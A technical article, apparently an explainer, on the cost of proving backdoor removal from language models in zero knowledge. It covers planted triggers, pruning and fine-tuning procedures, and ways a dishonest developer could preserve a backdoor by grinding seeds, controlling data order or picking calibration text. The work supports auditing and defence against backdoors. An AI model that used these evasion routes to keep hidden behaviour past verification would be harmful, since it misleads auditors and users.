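# The cost of proving backdoor removal in zero knowledge: pruning, merging, fine-tuning, latent adversarial training and distillation

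## Backdoors, the procedures that remove them, and what a proof of a procedure says

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary testing misses it because the network behaves normally on all other inputs. Developers have several ways to change a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to remove a backdoor whose trigger they do not know. A developer may then want to convince someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, that this was done. That person could check by repeating the whole run, but would need the weights and the training data, which companies usually keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can convince an outsider that a declared procedure turned the old weights into the new ones, without revealing anything else about either. Producing the proof takes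 far more computing than running the procedure, and the amount depends on which procedure the developer chose.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in language models of one to eight billion weights. Each trigger was a run of three random words. After "Chai Noor Strudel" the model continued in capital letters, and after "Toska Meraki Tartle" it wrote MY NAME IS BOB. Those behaviours are harmless and easy to score. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a harmful case in which a bank outsources the training of its loan classifier. The supplier keeps a secret key and later sells applicants a tiny change to the last digits of the requested amount that guarantees approval.

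### Why an auditor would ask for proof of removal

There are theoretical reasons to expect little from the obvious alternative, which is to look for the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. For some simple kinds of network, they also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be made infeasible to detect even with full access to the weights and training data.

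*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits this pessimism. If a backdoor entered only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger condition. This helps after an incident, when somebody has collected triggered inputs, but an auditor who only suspects a backdoor has no such inputs. It therefore makes sense to ask for removal without waiting for detection.

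The auditor will often face a model whose earlier training nobody proved, because many developers start from weights that another organisation trained, and no large model comes with a proof of its pretraining. It is reasonable to suspect a backdoor in such weights. According to research that Bouger and colleagues summarise, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is nearly constant, however large the model is. A proof of removal takes the old weights as they are, possibly backdoored, and covers only what happened to them next.

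*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines successful removal by two conditions. The repaired model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as the old model answered the same prompt without it, and its answers to prompts without the trigger should stay the same. This definition comes from a setting where the defender knows the trigger. When the trigger is unknown, the goal is the same, but nobody can test the first condition, which is the more important one.

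### Five removal procedures

Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole neurons. The developer picks the parts that seem to matter least, such as the smallest weights or the neurons that barely activate on clean inputs, and hopes that the backdoor depends on them.

Merging averages the weights of two or more models with the same architecture. If only one of them carries a given backdoor, averaging may weaken it enough that the trigger stops working.

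Fine-tuning continues training the model on data the developer believes is clean. Each step runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

Latent adversarial training is fine-tuning that attacks the model before each weight update. An inner loop searches for the small disturbance of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers that pass between layers) that makes the model misbehave most, and the update trains the model to behave well despite it. The disturbance stands in for the trigger, so the developer does not have to guess the trigger's text.

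Distillation discards the suspect weights and trains a new network, the student, from random weights. The student learns to reproduce the outputs of the old model, the teacher, on clean inputs. Those inputs should not contain the trigger, so the student should have no backdoored behaviour to copy.

### A proof about one multiplication

The prover runs the procedure and then produces a proof, which the verifier checks. A toy example with a single multiplication illustrates most of the ideas.

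Suppose the prover holds the secret numbers 3 and 5 and wants the verifier to accept that a third secret number is their product. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only remainders after division by 101 count. The prover hides 3 as the value at x = 0 of a line with a random slope, A(x) = 3 + 7x, and hides 5 the same way in B(x) = 5 + 2x. Multiplying the two lines gives C(x) = 15 + 41x + 14x², whose value at x = 0 is the product, 15. The prover then sends a commitment to each of the three polynomials, which is a short value that fixes the polynomial without revealing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare a commitment to a fingerprint. After that, the prover cannot change the polynomials but can open a commitment at a chosen point, which means proving what value the polynomial takes there.

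The verifier picks a random point between 1 and 100, say 10. The prover opens A(10) = 73, B(10) = 25 and C(10) = 7. The verifier multiplies 73 by 25 to get 1825, divides by 101, and accepts because the remainder, 7, equals C(10).

The witness is everything the prover keeps private, which here means the three numbers and the random coefficients around them. For a neural network, it contains the weights, activations, gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) and various auxiliary values, which is one reason proving is slow.

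Soundness means that a cheating prover almost never succeeds. Suppose the prover claims that 3 times 5 is 16. Then C differs from the true product of the lines. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes for at most 2 of the 100 possible challenges. Real systems replace 101 with a much larger prime, about 256 bits long in some of them, which makes the chance negligible. The prover must commit before learning the challenge, because a prover who knew it would be 10 could commit to 16 + 51x + 14x², which also gives 7 at that point.

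Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Because the slopes were random, 73 and 25 were as likely as any other pair of values, whatever the secrets were. Those two values determine the 7, so the verifier could have made up such a triple alone.

In the toy example, the proof saves no time, because checking it takes longer than multiplying 3 by 5. The gain comes with large tables of numbers, where the commitment stays short and one check at a random point can cover millions of entries. A proof is succinct when it is far smaller and faster to check than the computation it covers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines this by growth, requiring proof size and checking time to rise more slowly than the computation. In practice, the prover usually computes the challenges by hashing its own commitments, which means running them through a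 public scrambling function. The prover and verifier then don't need to exchange messages, and anyone can check the proof later.

### The statement to be proved

Write W for the old weights, D for the data, P for the procedure with all its settings, r for the seed that fixes every random choice in the run, and W′ for the new weights. P and r are public, and so are commitments to W, D and W′. The prover claims to know weights and data that match the three commitments and satisfy

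**W′ = P(W, D, r)**

All five procedures fit this description. Magnitude pruning needs no data or seed. In merging, W stands for several models. In fine-tuning, the seed fixes the order of the batches, and in latent adversarial training it may also fix the starting point of each search for a perturbation. In distillation, W is the teacher, and the student's initial weights are generated from r.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, formulate nearly the same claim for fine-tuning that starts from a public model. Their description of the procedure specifies the loss, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the numerical precision and the policy for seeds. This detail is necessary because the prover can choose anything P leaves unspecified. To allow for rounding, they also accept each new weight if it falls within a small interval around the exact result.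 This tolerance is a concern for backdoors. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, acknowledge that their method, which uses statistical tests instead of cryptographic proofs, misses small weight changes that could insert backdoors. An exact statement over whole numbers, with the rounding rule written into P, removes the tolerance.

The developer could prove that it repaired one model and then serve another, so users need some way to check that the model they get matches the commitment to W′. The commitment to D stops the developer from changing the data but doesn't show that they are clean. An auditor who cares about that can insist on a public dataset.

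### Commit first, then draw the seed

Random numbers are a concern even in a training run that otherwise follows the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues plant one of their backdoors by tampering only with the training algorithm's random choices, while the algorithm executes faithfully on the given data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports that an attacker can also introduce backdoors using only natural data, by controlling the order of the training examples.

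Suppose that one seed in a thousand leaves a backdoor working after fine-tuning. A prover who can choose the seed needs about a thousand trial runs to find one that does, and can then produce a valid proof for that run. If the prover must instead commit to W, D and P before receiving a single seed from outside, the backdoor survives only one time in a thousand. Committing after the seed is known is as bad as choosing the seed, because the prover can adjust the old weights or arrange the dataset so that the shuffle yields the order it wants.

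Choi and colleagues derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated order. They also let the prover add a 32-bit number so that honest developers can repeat an experiment. This may do little harm for their purpose, which was to stop forged training records, but in backdoor removal it gives the prover about 4.3 billion seeds to try, each requiring one run of the procedure. Deriving the seed from a hash of the commitments has the same weakness, since a prover can get a new seed by changing the random padding that hides the weights, which produces a new commitment to the same weights. Each try takes little compute when the procedure is quick and a great deal when it is distillation.

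So the prover must not control the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues list three options: the verifier supplies the randomness, the prover shows that it sampled the randomness correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict, and suggests mixing in the prover's identity. These methods work only if the auditor also counts attempts. Otherwise, a prover who dislikes the outcome could report a crash, commit again and wait for the next block.

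### Execution is one claim, removal another

A proof that W′ = P(W, D, r) shows only that W′ is the output of the declared procedure P, not that P removes backdoors. For example, a developer could declare a procedure that consists of one fine-tuning step with a learning rate of zero. The proof would be valid, but the weights would not change, so the backdoor would remain.

As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained their backdoored models for 20 steps on ordinary text without triggers, in batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in total. The backdoors still worked as before. A zero-knowledge proof of this run would have correctly certified fine-tuning on clean data, even though the fine-tuning removed no backdoors. The run was short and used a modest learning rate, so it does not show that clean fine-tuning always fails. When 1% of the examples contained one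 known trigger followed by normal text, 20 steps largely suppressed that backdoor and sometimes others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoors can survive gradient descent.

Some removal procedures have a mathematical guarantee. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives one that removes every backdoor from a model without detecting any, provided that the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one with a few dominant components when written as a sum of waves. Together with the theorem, a proof that such a procedure was run would prove that the backdoors were removed, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish the condition for a language model. Whether any of the five procedures above removes backdoors is an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from trials on models with planted backdoors.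 Liang and colleagues instead prove a claim about behaviour, namely how a committed model scores on inputs the auditor picks afterwards, but an auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it.

### Who pays for what

A proof's overhead consists of the prover's computing time, the verifier's computing time, and the size of the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports all three for an image classifier with 10 million weights and batches of 16. The prover needs 15 minutes per training iteration, the verifier needs 130 milliseconds, and the proof takes up 1.63 megabytes. Only the prover's time grows with the number of iterations, so a thousand iterations would take about 250 hours to prove at that rate. *VeriDP*, a system for proving training that adds noise to protect individual records, scales similarly.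 Its proving time rises in proportion to the number of samples, while checking stays at 2 to 5 milliseconds and the proof at 3 to 4 kilobytes.

Checking a proof takes little enough time to ignore for most purposes, so the prover's time determines whether proving a given procedure is practical for a developer. The systems that Xia and colleagues survey cover inference, training steps, fine-tuning with LoRA (which freezes the base weights and trains small matrices added to them) and audits of training. No published system appears to target pruning, latent adversarial training or distillation as a way of removing backdoors, so the proving time for those three has to be estimated.

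## Where the cost of proving a neural-network computation comes from

Estimating the cost of proving pruning, latent adversarial training or distillation requires adding up smaller costs that researchers have measured in other proofs. The prover first converts the model to whole numbers. It then proves that the matrix products, which make up most of a neural network's arithmetic, are correct, and uses a different technique for the functions between them. It also has to commit to nearly every number involved and later open those commitments.

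### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, while the proof uses remainders modulo a prime, as in the toy example with 101. These remainders form what mathematicians call a finite field. Liang and colleagues convert each number by multiplying it by a public scale, rounding down and taking the remainder. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.347 becomes 347, and −0.25 becomes the prime minus 250, which behaves like −250 in sums and products. This format is called fixed-point because every number keeps the same number of digits after the point.

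Multiplying two such numbers also multiplies their scales. To multiply 0.5 by 0.25, the prover multiplies 500 by 250 and gets 125,000, which represents 0.125 at a scale of a million. The prover then has to scale the result back to 125 and prove that it rounded correctly.

The conversion slows arithmetic because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, and one multiplication modulo a 256-bit prime takes many smaller multiplications. Some recent systems use numbers of only 31 to 64 bits, according to Xia and colleagues. The prover must also rerun the whole model in this slower arithmetic to produce the witness.

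Fixed-point results differ slightly from what a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) would calculate. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, where the same rounding problem occurs with larger numbers. The order of the additions on a GPU can vary from run to run, and so can the result, whereas a sum in a finite field is the same in any order.

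Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where they want to prove that particular GPU operations took place. The gap seems less serious for backdoor removal. The auditor cares about the weights users receive, so the developer can define the procedure in fixed-point arithmetic, run it that way and deploy the resulting weights. The trials that test whether the procedure removes backdoors should then use the same arithmetic.

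It is also unclear how well training works in such a format, and Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem. With a scale of 1,000, a weight update of 0.0001 rounds to zero, so training needs a much finer scale. The evidence from inference is reassuring. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) replaced the nonlinear functions of language models with 16-bit tables and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.0001 in six combinations of model and dataset.

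### Matrix products

Suppose Y is the product of a table of activations X and a table of weights W. The prover could prove each multiplication separately, but there are billions of them. Instead, it uses an identity that covers the whole product at once:

**Y(u, v) = Σ_b X(u, b) · W(b, v)**

Here u stands for a row, v for a column, and b runs over the positions summed in the multiplication. For actual rows and columns, this is the definition of a matrix product. It is useful because it also holds at points outside the tables.

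Take a 2 by 2 example, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1. Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each table has exactly one formula without squares that gives the right entry at every row r and column c:

- X(r, c) = 1 + 2r + c
- W(r, c) = 5 + 2r + c
- Y(r, c) = 19 + 24r + 3c + 4rc

Such a formula is called the table's multilinear extension. The verifier picks a random point, say u = 2 and v = 3. The tables have no row 2 or column 3, but the formulas still have values there. The prover claims that Y(2, 3) = 100. By the identity, this should equal X(2, 0) · W(0, 3) + X(2, 1) · W(1, 3), which is 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 = 100.

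The verifier can't calculate that sum because X and W are secret, so the two parties use the sumcheck. The prover sends the polynomial g(t) = X(2, t) · W(t, 3), which is 40 + 18t + 2t². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100 and then picks a random t, say 4, where g(4) is 144, or 43 modulo 101. This reduces the claim about a sum to a claim about one point. The prover then opens its commitments to show that X(2, 4) = 9 and W(4, 3) = 16, and their product is 144, as required.

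If the prover had changed the 50 in Y to 51, Y(2, 3) would be 5 instead of 100, modulo 101. To support this value, the prover would need a different polynomial, with g(0) + g(1) = 5. In a large field, a random t would almost certainly expose the change, as with the false product in the toy example.

Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so two terms take one round and 4,096 terms take 12. The polynomials would leak information about the secret tables, so Liang and colleagues mask them with random polynomials, which requires one more commitment per sumcheck.

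A sumcheck takes far less arithmetic than the matrix multiplication it checks. Multiplying 2,048 rows of activations by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes about 34 billion multiply-adds, while the sumcheck only has to pass over the activations and weights, about 25 million numbers in total. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a prover specialised for matrix multiplication can be a fraction of a percent slower than the multiplication alone. In the benchmarks of Liang and colleagues, matrix products with weights took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds out of a total of 41 to 59 seconds, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and inputs of 512 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads).

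Backward passes also consist mostly of matrix products, and *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its proofs of LoRA fine-tuning on the same identity. Proving the addition of two tables requires no sumcheck, because the extension of their sum is the sum of their extensions.

These savings depend on exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point computation that the GPU performed, and they allow about 90 constraints (small equations that the prover must satisfy) for each multiply-add. Checking every multiply-add this way would take too much computation, so their design checks only a sample of the entries in the result.

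### Lookups for everything else

Arithmetic in a finite field consists of addition and multiplication, which makes the functions between the matrix products awkward to express. ReLU, an activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, but the elements of the field are remainders, which have no order. For example, −1 and 100 are the same number modulo 101. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to one, requires exponentials and a division.

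In a lookup argument, prover and verifier agree on a public table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in the computation appears there. For ReLU on whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table contains (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the network applied ReLU to −1, 2 and −1 again. The prover commits to its three pairs and to a count of how often each table entry occurs. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and each pair turns into one number, the input plus 10 times the output. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22. For another random number β, the prover shows that

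**1/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22) + 1/(β − 1) = 2/(β − 1) + 1/(β + 22)**

The left side has one fraction for each use of the function, and the right side has one for each table entry that occurs, multiplied by that entry's count. If the prover had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(β + 9), and no counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of β. Both sides are sums, so a sumcheck completes the proof.

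The prover has to commit to the fractions and counts as well as the values, as in the protocol of Liao and colleagues. Each use of a nonlinear function therefore adds several numbers to the witness.

The table doubles in size with each extra bit of input, so a 16-bit input needs 65,536 entries and a 32-bit input needs over four billion. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe splitting a large input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, each with its own small table. This works well for exponentials because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so Liang and colleagues look up each piece separately and multiply the results.

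Even so, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for their four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Each attention head in a layer scores every token against the others, so a layer with 32 heads has about 8.4 million scores for a 512-token input. Doubling the input length quadruples that number. The percentages come from adding up separately timed operations on synthetic data, so they could differ in a complete proof.

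The prover can also use lookups for comparisons. To prove that one number is at least as large as another, the prover shows that their difference appears in a table of non-negative numbers up to some limit. If the limit is large, the prover can split the difference into pieces, as with any other input. Proving magnitude pruning requires such comparisons because the developer has to show which weights fall below a threshold.

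### Checking an answer instead of finding it

The prover doesn't have to prove how it found an answer if a shorter calculation confirms that the answer is right. For example, to prove the result of dividing 1,000 by 7, it can commit to the quotient 142 and the remainder 6. It then proves that 7 · 142 + 6 = 1,000 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 6. This takes one multiplication and one range check instead of the steps of long division.

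Square roots work the same way. The square root of 2,000,000, rounded down, is 1,414, because 1,414² is 1,999,396 and 1,415² is 2,002,225. A computer would normally find it by repeatedly improving a guess, but the proof needs only the two squares and two comparisons.

Benno and colleagues call the number the prover supplies an advice value, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the general method hint-and-verify. In their design, calculations outside the proof add no constraints. A floating-point division or square root requires about 200 constraints, little more than two multiply-adds. This matters for training because Adam, a widely used optimizer, computes a square root and a division for every weight at every step.

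No similar shortcut is known for checking a whole training run. To show that some weights are the exact result of a thousand gradient steps on particular data, a prover has to prove the steps.

### Commitments and openings

Each sumcheck ends with claims such as X(2, 4) = 9, which the prover can prove only by opening a commitment. For large models, committing and opening both take considerable time.

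Liang and colleagues use a commitment based on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Given the result, it is infeasible to work out how many times a point was added to itself. They arrange the table as a rectangle. For each row, they multiply every number by a fixed public point and add up the results, plus a random multiple of another point to hide the row. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights. On an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2020, the commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about 15 to 17 minutes for a model with 7 billion.

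Other implementations are faster. Xia and colleagues list times of 156 to 554 seconds for Liao and colleagues' LoRA system, now called VeriLoRA, on models of 3 to 13 billion weights. If the longest time belongs to the largest model, that is roughly 40 to 50 seconds per billion weights.

A developer can reuse the commitment to a model in every later proof about it. But a removal procedure produces new weights, so its proof needs commitments to both the old and the new weights. At Liang and colleagues' rate, the two commitments together take about half an hour for a model with 7 billion weights.

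Openings are harder to reuse because every proof ends at new random points. To calculate the value at a single point, the prover has to combine numbers from the entire table, so it has to go over all the weights again for each forward pass or training step. In VeriLoRA, this takes nearly the same time for short and long inputs.

Activations and gradients are numerous and need new commitments each time. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program processes one layer at a time.

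### Which part takes longest

Xia and colleagues measured how six publicly available proof programs divide their time among eight categories: producing the witness, sumchecks, lookups, commitments, openings, hashing and encoding, moving data, and everything else. They normally ran each configuration once to warm up and three times for measurement, but ran some of the slower ones only once or twice. Inputs ranged from 64 to 2,048 tokens for LoRA fine-tuning, and some of the other programs supported only part of that range.

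The programs use different number formats, security levels and hardware, so the researchers compared percentages instead of absolute times. The step that took the largest share of the time depended on the program, and sometimes on the input length, although the researchers had expected that commitments and openings might take the largest share everywhere.

| Program | What it proved | Largest cost |
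|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-weight model, 1,024 tokens | Openings, 35.9% |
| zkLLM | The same layer, 2,048 tokens | Producing the witness, 44.0% |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model, 64 tokens | Openings, 46.7% |
| DeepProve | Inference with a 0.27-billion-weight model | Sumchecks and lookups that its timers could not separate, 45–63% |
| Expander | One transformer block | Sumchecks, 80–85% |
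| ZKTorch | A small block without attention | Commitments, 56.3% |

VeriDP, the program for training with added noise, spent almost no time on commitments or openings, but it handles only small networks. Most of the programs that can handle large language models use sumchecks and elliptic curves, so the comparison provides less evidence about other designs at that scale.

Because no category dominates, speeding up one has a limited effect. Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a system that makes sumchecks about eight times faster but shortens the complete proof by a factor of only 1.27 to 1.64. They also tried four optimizations to zkLLM. Some helped and others hurt, and the total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

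Verification in VeriLoRA was slower than usual, taking 14 to 31% as long as proving. That would burden an auditor who has to check thousands of steps separately.

### The time for one forward pass

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, is the main source of timings for a forward pass through a large model. Its developers reported 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. The results of Xia and colleagues seem much better at first sight, because they list 47.8 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and the same input length. That figure covers just one layer. The model has 32 layers, so a full forward pass would take about 25.5 minutes, almost twice as long as the published time for the larger model.

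Xia and colleagues ran a reworked public version of the program with random weights on a slower variant of the A100, and they don't regard their result as a replication. Halving the input to 1,024 tokens reduced the time per layer to 33.6 seconds.

The reworked code also does not tie the values of the weights to the claim being proved, so the proof still passed when the researchers changed only those values. A proof of backdoor removal needs that connection, so these timings may leave out some of the computation it requires.

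### How much slower than running the model

Researchers often express proving time as a multiple of the time the same computation takes without a proof. Liao and colleagues report a factor of about a thousand for a LoRA step. Xia and colleagues measured the Liao program again and obtained factors of 5,000 to 11,100 for a model with 7 billion weights.

The higher factors seem implausible for a complete step. The proof took 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, so a factor of 11,100 would mean that the step took 23 milliseconds without a proof. The forward pass alone requires about 14 trillion multiply-adds, which would take an A100 at least 90 milliseconds, since it can do at most about 156 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison run probably covered only part of the model. If the 253 seconds cover all of it, the true factor is closer to a thousand.

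The factor of 249 that Xia and colleagues give for a zkLLM layer is probably too low. It implies that one layer takes 0.19 seconds without a proof, or about six seconds for all 32 layers, but an A100 should finish them in well under one second. Estimates in seconds are therefore safer than ones based on these factors.

Other published estimates are much larger. Benno and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000. For AI training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At a factor of a thousand, proving an hour of training on one GPU would take about six weeks on the same GPU, compared with 57 years at a factor of 500,000. The factor of a thousand comes from a specialised program that leaves the base weights unchanged, so it may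 be too low for training that updates every weight.

### A formula for the total

Most of the cost of a removal proof fits into four terms:

**Total = C + O + n_F · F + n_S · S**

C is the time to commit to the old and new weights. O is the time to prove operations on the weights themselves, such as comparing them with a threshold or averaging them. F is the time to prove one forward pass, and n_F is the number of such proofs. S is the time to prove one training step, which consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update, and n_S is the number of steps.

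F and S each include their own lookups, openings and commitments to activations, and both grow with the length and number of the inputs. If a step changes every weight, S also includes commitments to the intermediate weights. The formula leaves out memory. A machine with too little memory may be unable to produce the proof, no matter how long it runs.

F and S should come from the same program. Combining zkLLM's 25.5 minutes for a forward pass with VeriLoRA's 253 seconds for a LoRA step, for example, would suggest that a training step takes less time to prove than the forward pass it contains.

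As the number of training steps grows, proving them soon takes longer than making the commitments. For a model with 7 billion weights, C is about half an hour at the rate of Liang and colleagues, whereas proving a thousand LoRA steps at 253 seconds each would take about 70 hours.

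## Pruning and merging: proving operations on the weights alone

Pruning and merging involve no gradient steps, so n_S · S drops out of the formula for total proving time. Their simplest forms don't run the model either, which leaves only C, the commitments to the old and new weights, and O, the proof of the operation on the weights. But many pruning rules run the model to decide which weights to remove, and proving those forward passes can take far longer than everything else. Nobody seems to have timed a proof of pruning or merging, so the times are estimates.

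### One threshold instead of a sort

A mask M is a table of the same shape as the weights, with a 1 for every weight the developer keeps and a 0 for every weight it removes. If the procedure keeps k weights, the prover has to show that the entries of M add up to k and that

**W′ = M · W and M · (1 − M) = 0**

Both products are entrywise. The second equation holds only if every entry of M is 0 or 1. A large model has billions of these equations, but the prover can combine them. It multiplies each equation by its own factor, derived from the verifier's randomness, and uses a sumcheck to prove that the weighted total is zero. If any equation fails, the total is almost certainly not zero.

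So far, nothing restricts which weights the prover removes. A dishonest prover could keep the weights that the backdoor depends on, so the proof must also show that the mask follows the declared rule. In magnitude pruning, the developer removes the weights closest to zero. Finding them takes a sort or something similar, but the prover can state a threshold t and prove one comparison per weight instead of proving the sort.

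Suppose a layer has eight weights, written as whole numbers, and the developer has to remove half of them. The prover states t = 18.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 12 | −3 | 45 | −20 | 7 | −31 | 2 | 18 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New weight | 0 | 0 | 45 | −20 | 0 | −31 | 0 | 18 |
| Difference | 5 | 14 | 27 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 0 |

The difference is the weight's size minus 18 if the weight is kept, and 17 minus its size if it is pruned. All eight differences are non-negative, so the prover can use a lookup argument to show that they appear in a table of the integers from 0 to 63. The mask sums to 4, as required.

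If the prover tried to keep −3 and remove 18 instead, no threshold would make the mask pass. The difference for −3 would be 3 − 18 = −15, which is not in the table. Lowering the threshold to 3 would fix that, but the removal of 12 would then give 2 − 12 = −10, which is also not in the table.

The prover also has to prove the absolute value of each negative weight. It can do this by supplying the absolute value as an advice value and showing that it is not negative and that its square equals the square of the weight. If the weights are 16-bit and the developer is willing to reveal t, a public table with 65,536 entries can instead list every possible old weight with its mask entry and new weight, so one lookup per weight proves the whole operation.

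Real models have many ties. Seven billion weights in a 16-bit format share 65,536 possible values, so a value occurs about 100,000 times on average. If the prover could choose which weights exactly at the threshold to keep, it would have some freedom to protect a backdoor. The comparisons in the example prevent this by forcing the prover to keep all of them. The number kept may then differ slightly from k, so the auditor has to allow for that.

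A model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 billion comparisons. A forward pass over 2,048 tokens computes about 4.3 billion attention scores (32 layers, 32 heads and 2,048² scores per head), and each score takes several lookups. With one lookup per weight, O should therefore be no larger than F, the time to prove one forward pass.

### Rules that run the model first

Plain magnitude pruning harms large language models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) reports that removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way raised its perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29. In *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023), the same treatment reduced the average accuracy of a model with 175 billion weights on five tasks from 70% to 31%, close to random guessing. One reason is that a few activations in large models are about a hundred times larger than the rest,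 so a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies one of them.

Sun and colleagues' rule, Wanda, takes this into account. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of that input's squares over a set of calibration texts. Suppose an output has the weights 3 and 5, and their inputs have norms of 100 and 10. The scores are 300 and 50, so Wanda removes the 5, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the 3. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 after Wanda removed half its weights.

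Proving the scores requires proving the activations, which takes one forward-pass proof per calibration text. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences of ordinary web text, so n_F is 128. At the estimated 25.5 minutes per proof for zkLLM, these proofs take more than two days, compared with about half an hour for the commitments. One pass per sequence is enough even though the weights change during pruning, because Wanda prunes the layers in order and calculates each layer's input with the earlier layers already pruned. The activations are therefore those of a forward pass through the new weights.

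The other additions are small. The prover can avoid square roots by comparing squared scores, which have the same order. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, so each row of each weight table has its own threshold. LLaMA-7B has about 1.4 million rows, far fewer than its billions of weights.

The developer can also use less calibration text, since each sequence needs its own forward-pass proof. With a single sequence, Sun and colleagues still got a perplexity of 7.66, only 0.4 higher than with 128. The seed should then determine which sequence is taken from a public dataset. Otherwise the prover could search for a text that causes Wanda to leave the backdoor intact.

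Another of their experiments suggests a way to avoid the forward passes. When Sun and colleagues applied magnitude pruning separately to each group of weights that multiply the same input, perplexity was 8.86 instead of 17.29. Wanda scales every score in such a group by the same input size, so it removes the same weights as magnitude pruning. Proving this version requires more thresholds than proving ordinary magnitude pruning, but no data or forward passes.

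### Checking SparseGPT's corrections

SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. Suppose an output has weights 3 and 10, and two calibration tokens have inputs (2, −1) and (1, 0). The outputs are 3 · 2 + 10 · (−1) = −4 and 3 · 1 + 10 · 0 = 3. Removing the first weight changes them to −10 and 0. If the second weight also changes from 10 to 4, they become −4 and 0, which is as close to the original outputs as the remaining weight can get.

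To find this correction, SparseGPT multiplies the table of inputs by its own transpose, which gives a matrix H with rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1). (The real algorithm also adds a small number to the diagonal.) SparseGPT then uses the inverse of H, which the prover can supply as another advice value, here with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). The prover must show that the product of H and this inverse has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries are usually fractions, so the proof has to allow for a small rounding error in each.

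The corrections themselves seem harder to prove. SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight table one at a time, and each removal changes the weights to its right. But the final result satisfies a single equation:

**W − W′ = E · U**

U is a triangular factor of the inverse and can again be checked by multiplication. In the example, its rows are (1, 2) and (0, 1). E contains a number for each removed weight and zeros for the others. Here E is (3, 0), and its product with U is (3, 6), the difference between the old weights (3, 10) and the new weights (0, 4). Because W′ must be zero wherever the mask is zero, the equation determines the other values. One matrix product therefore replaces thousands of successive updates. SparseGPT chooses its mask for 128 columns at a time, using partly corrected weights, so the prover needs a second product to calculate those weights.

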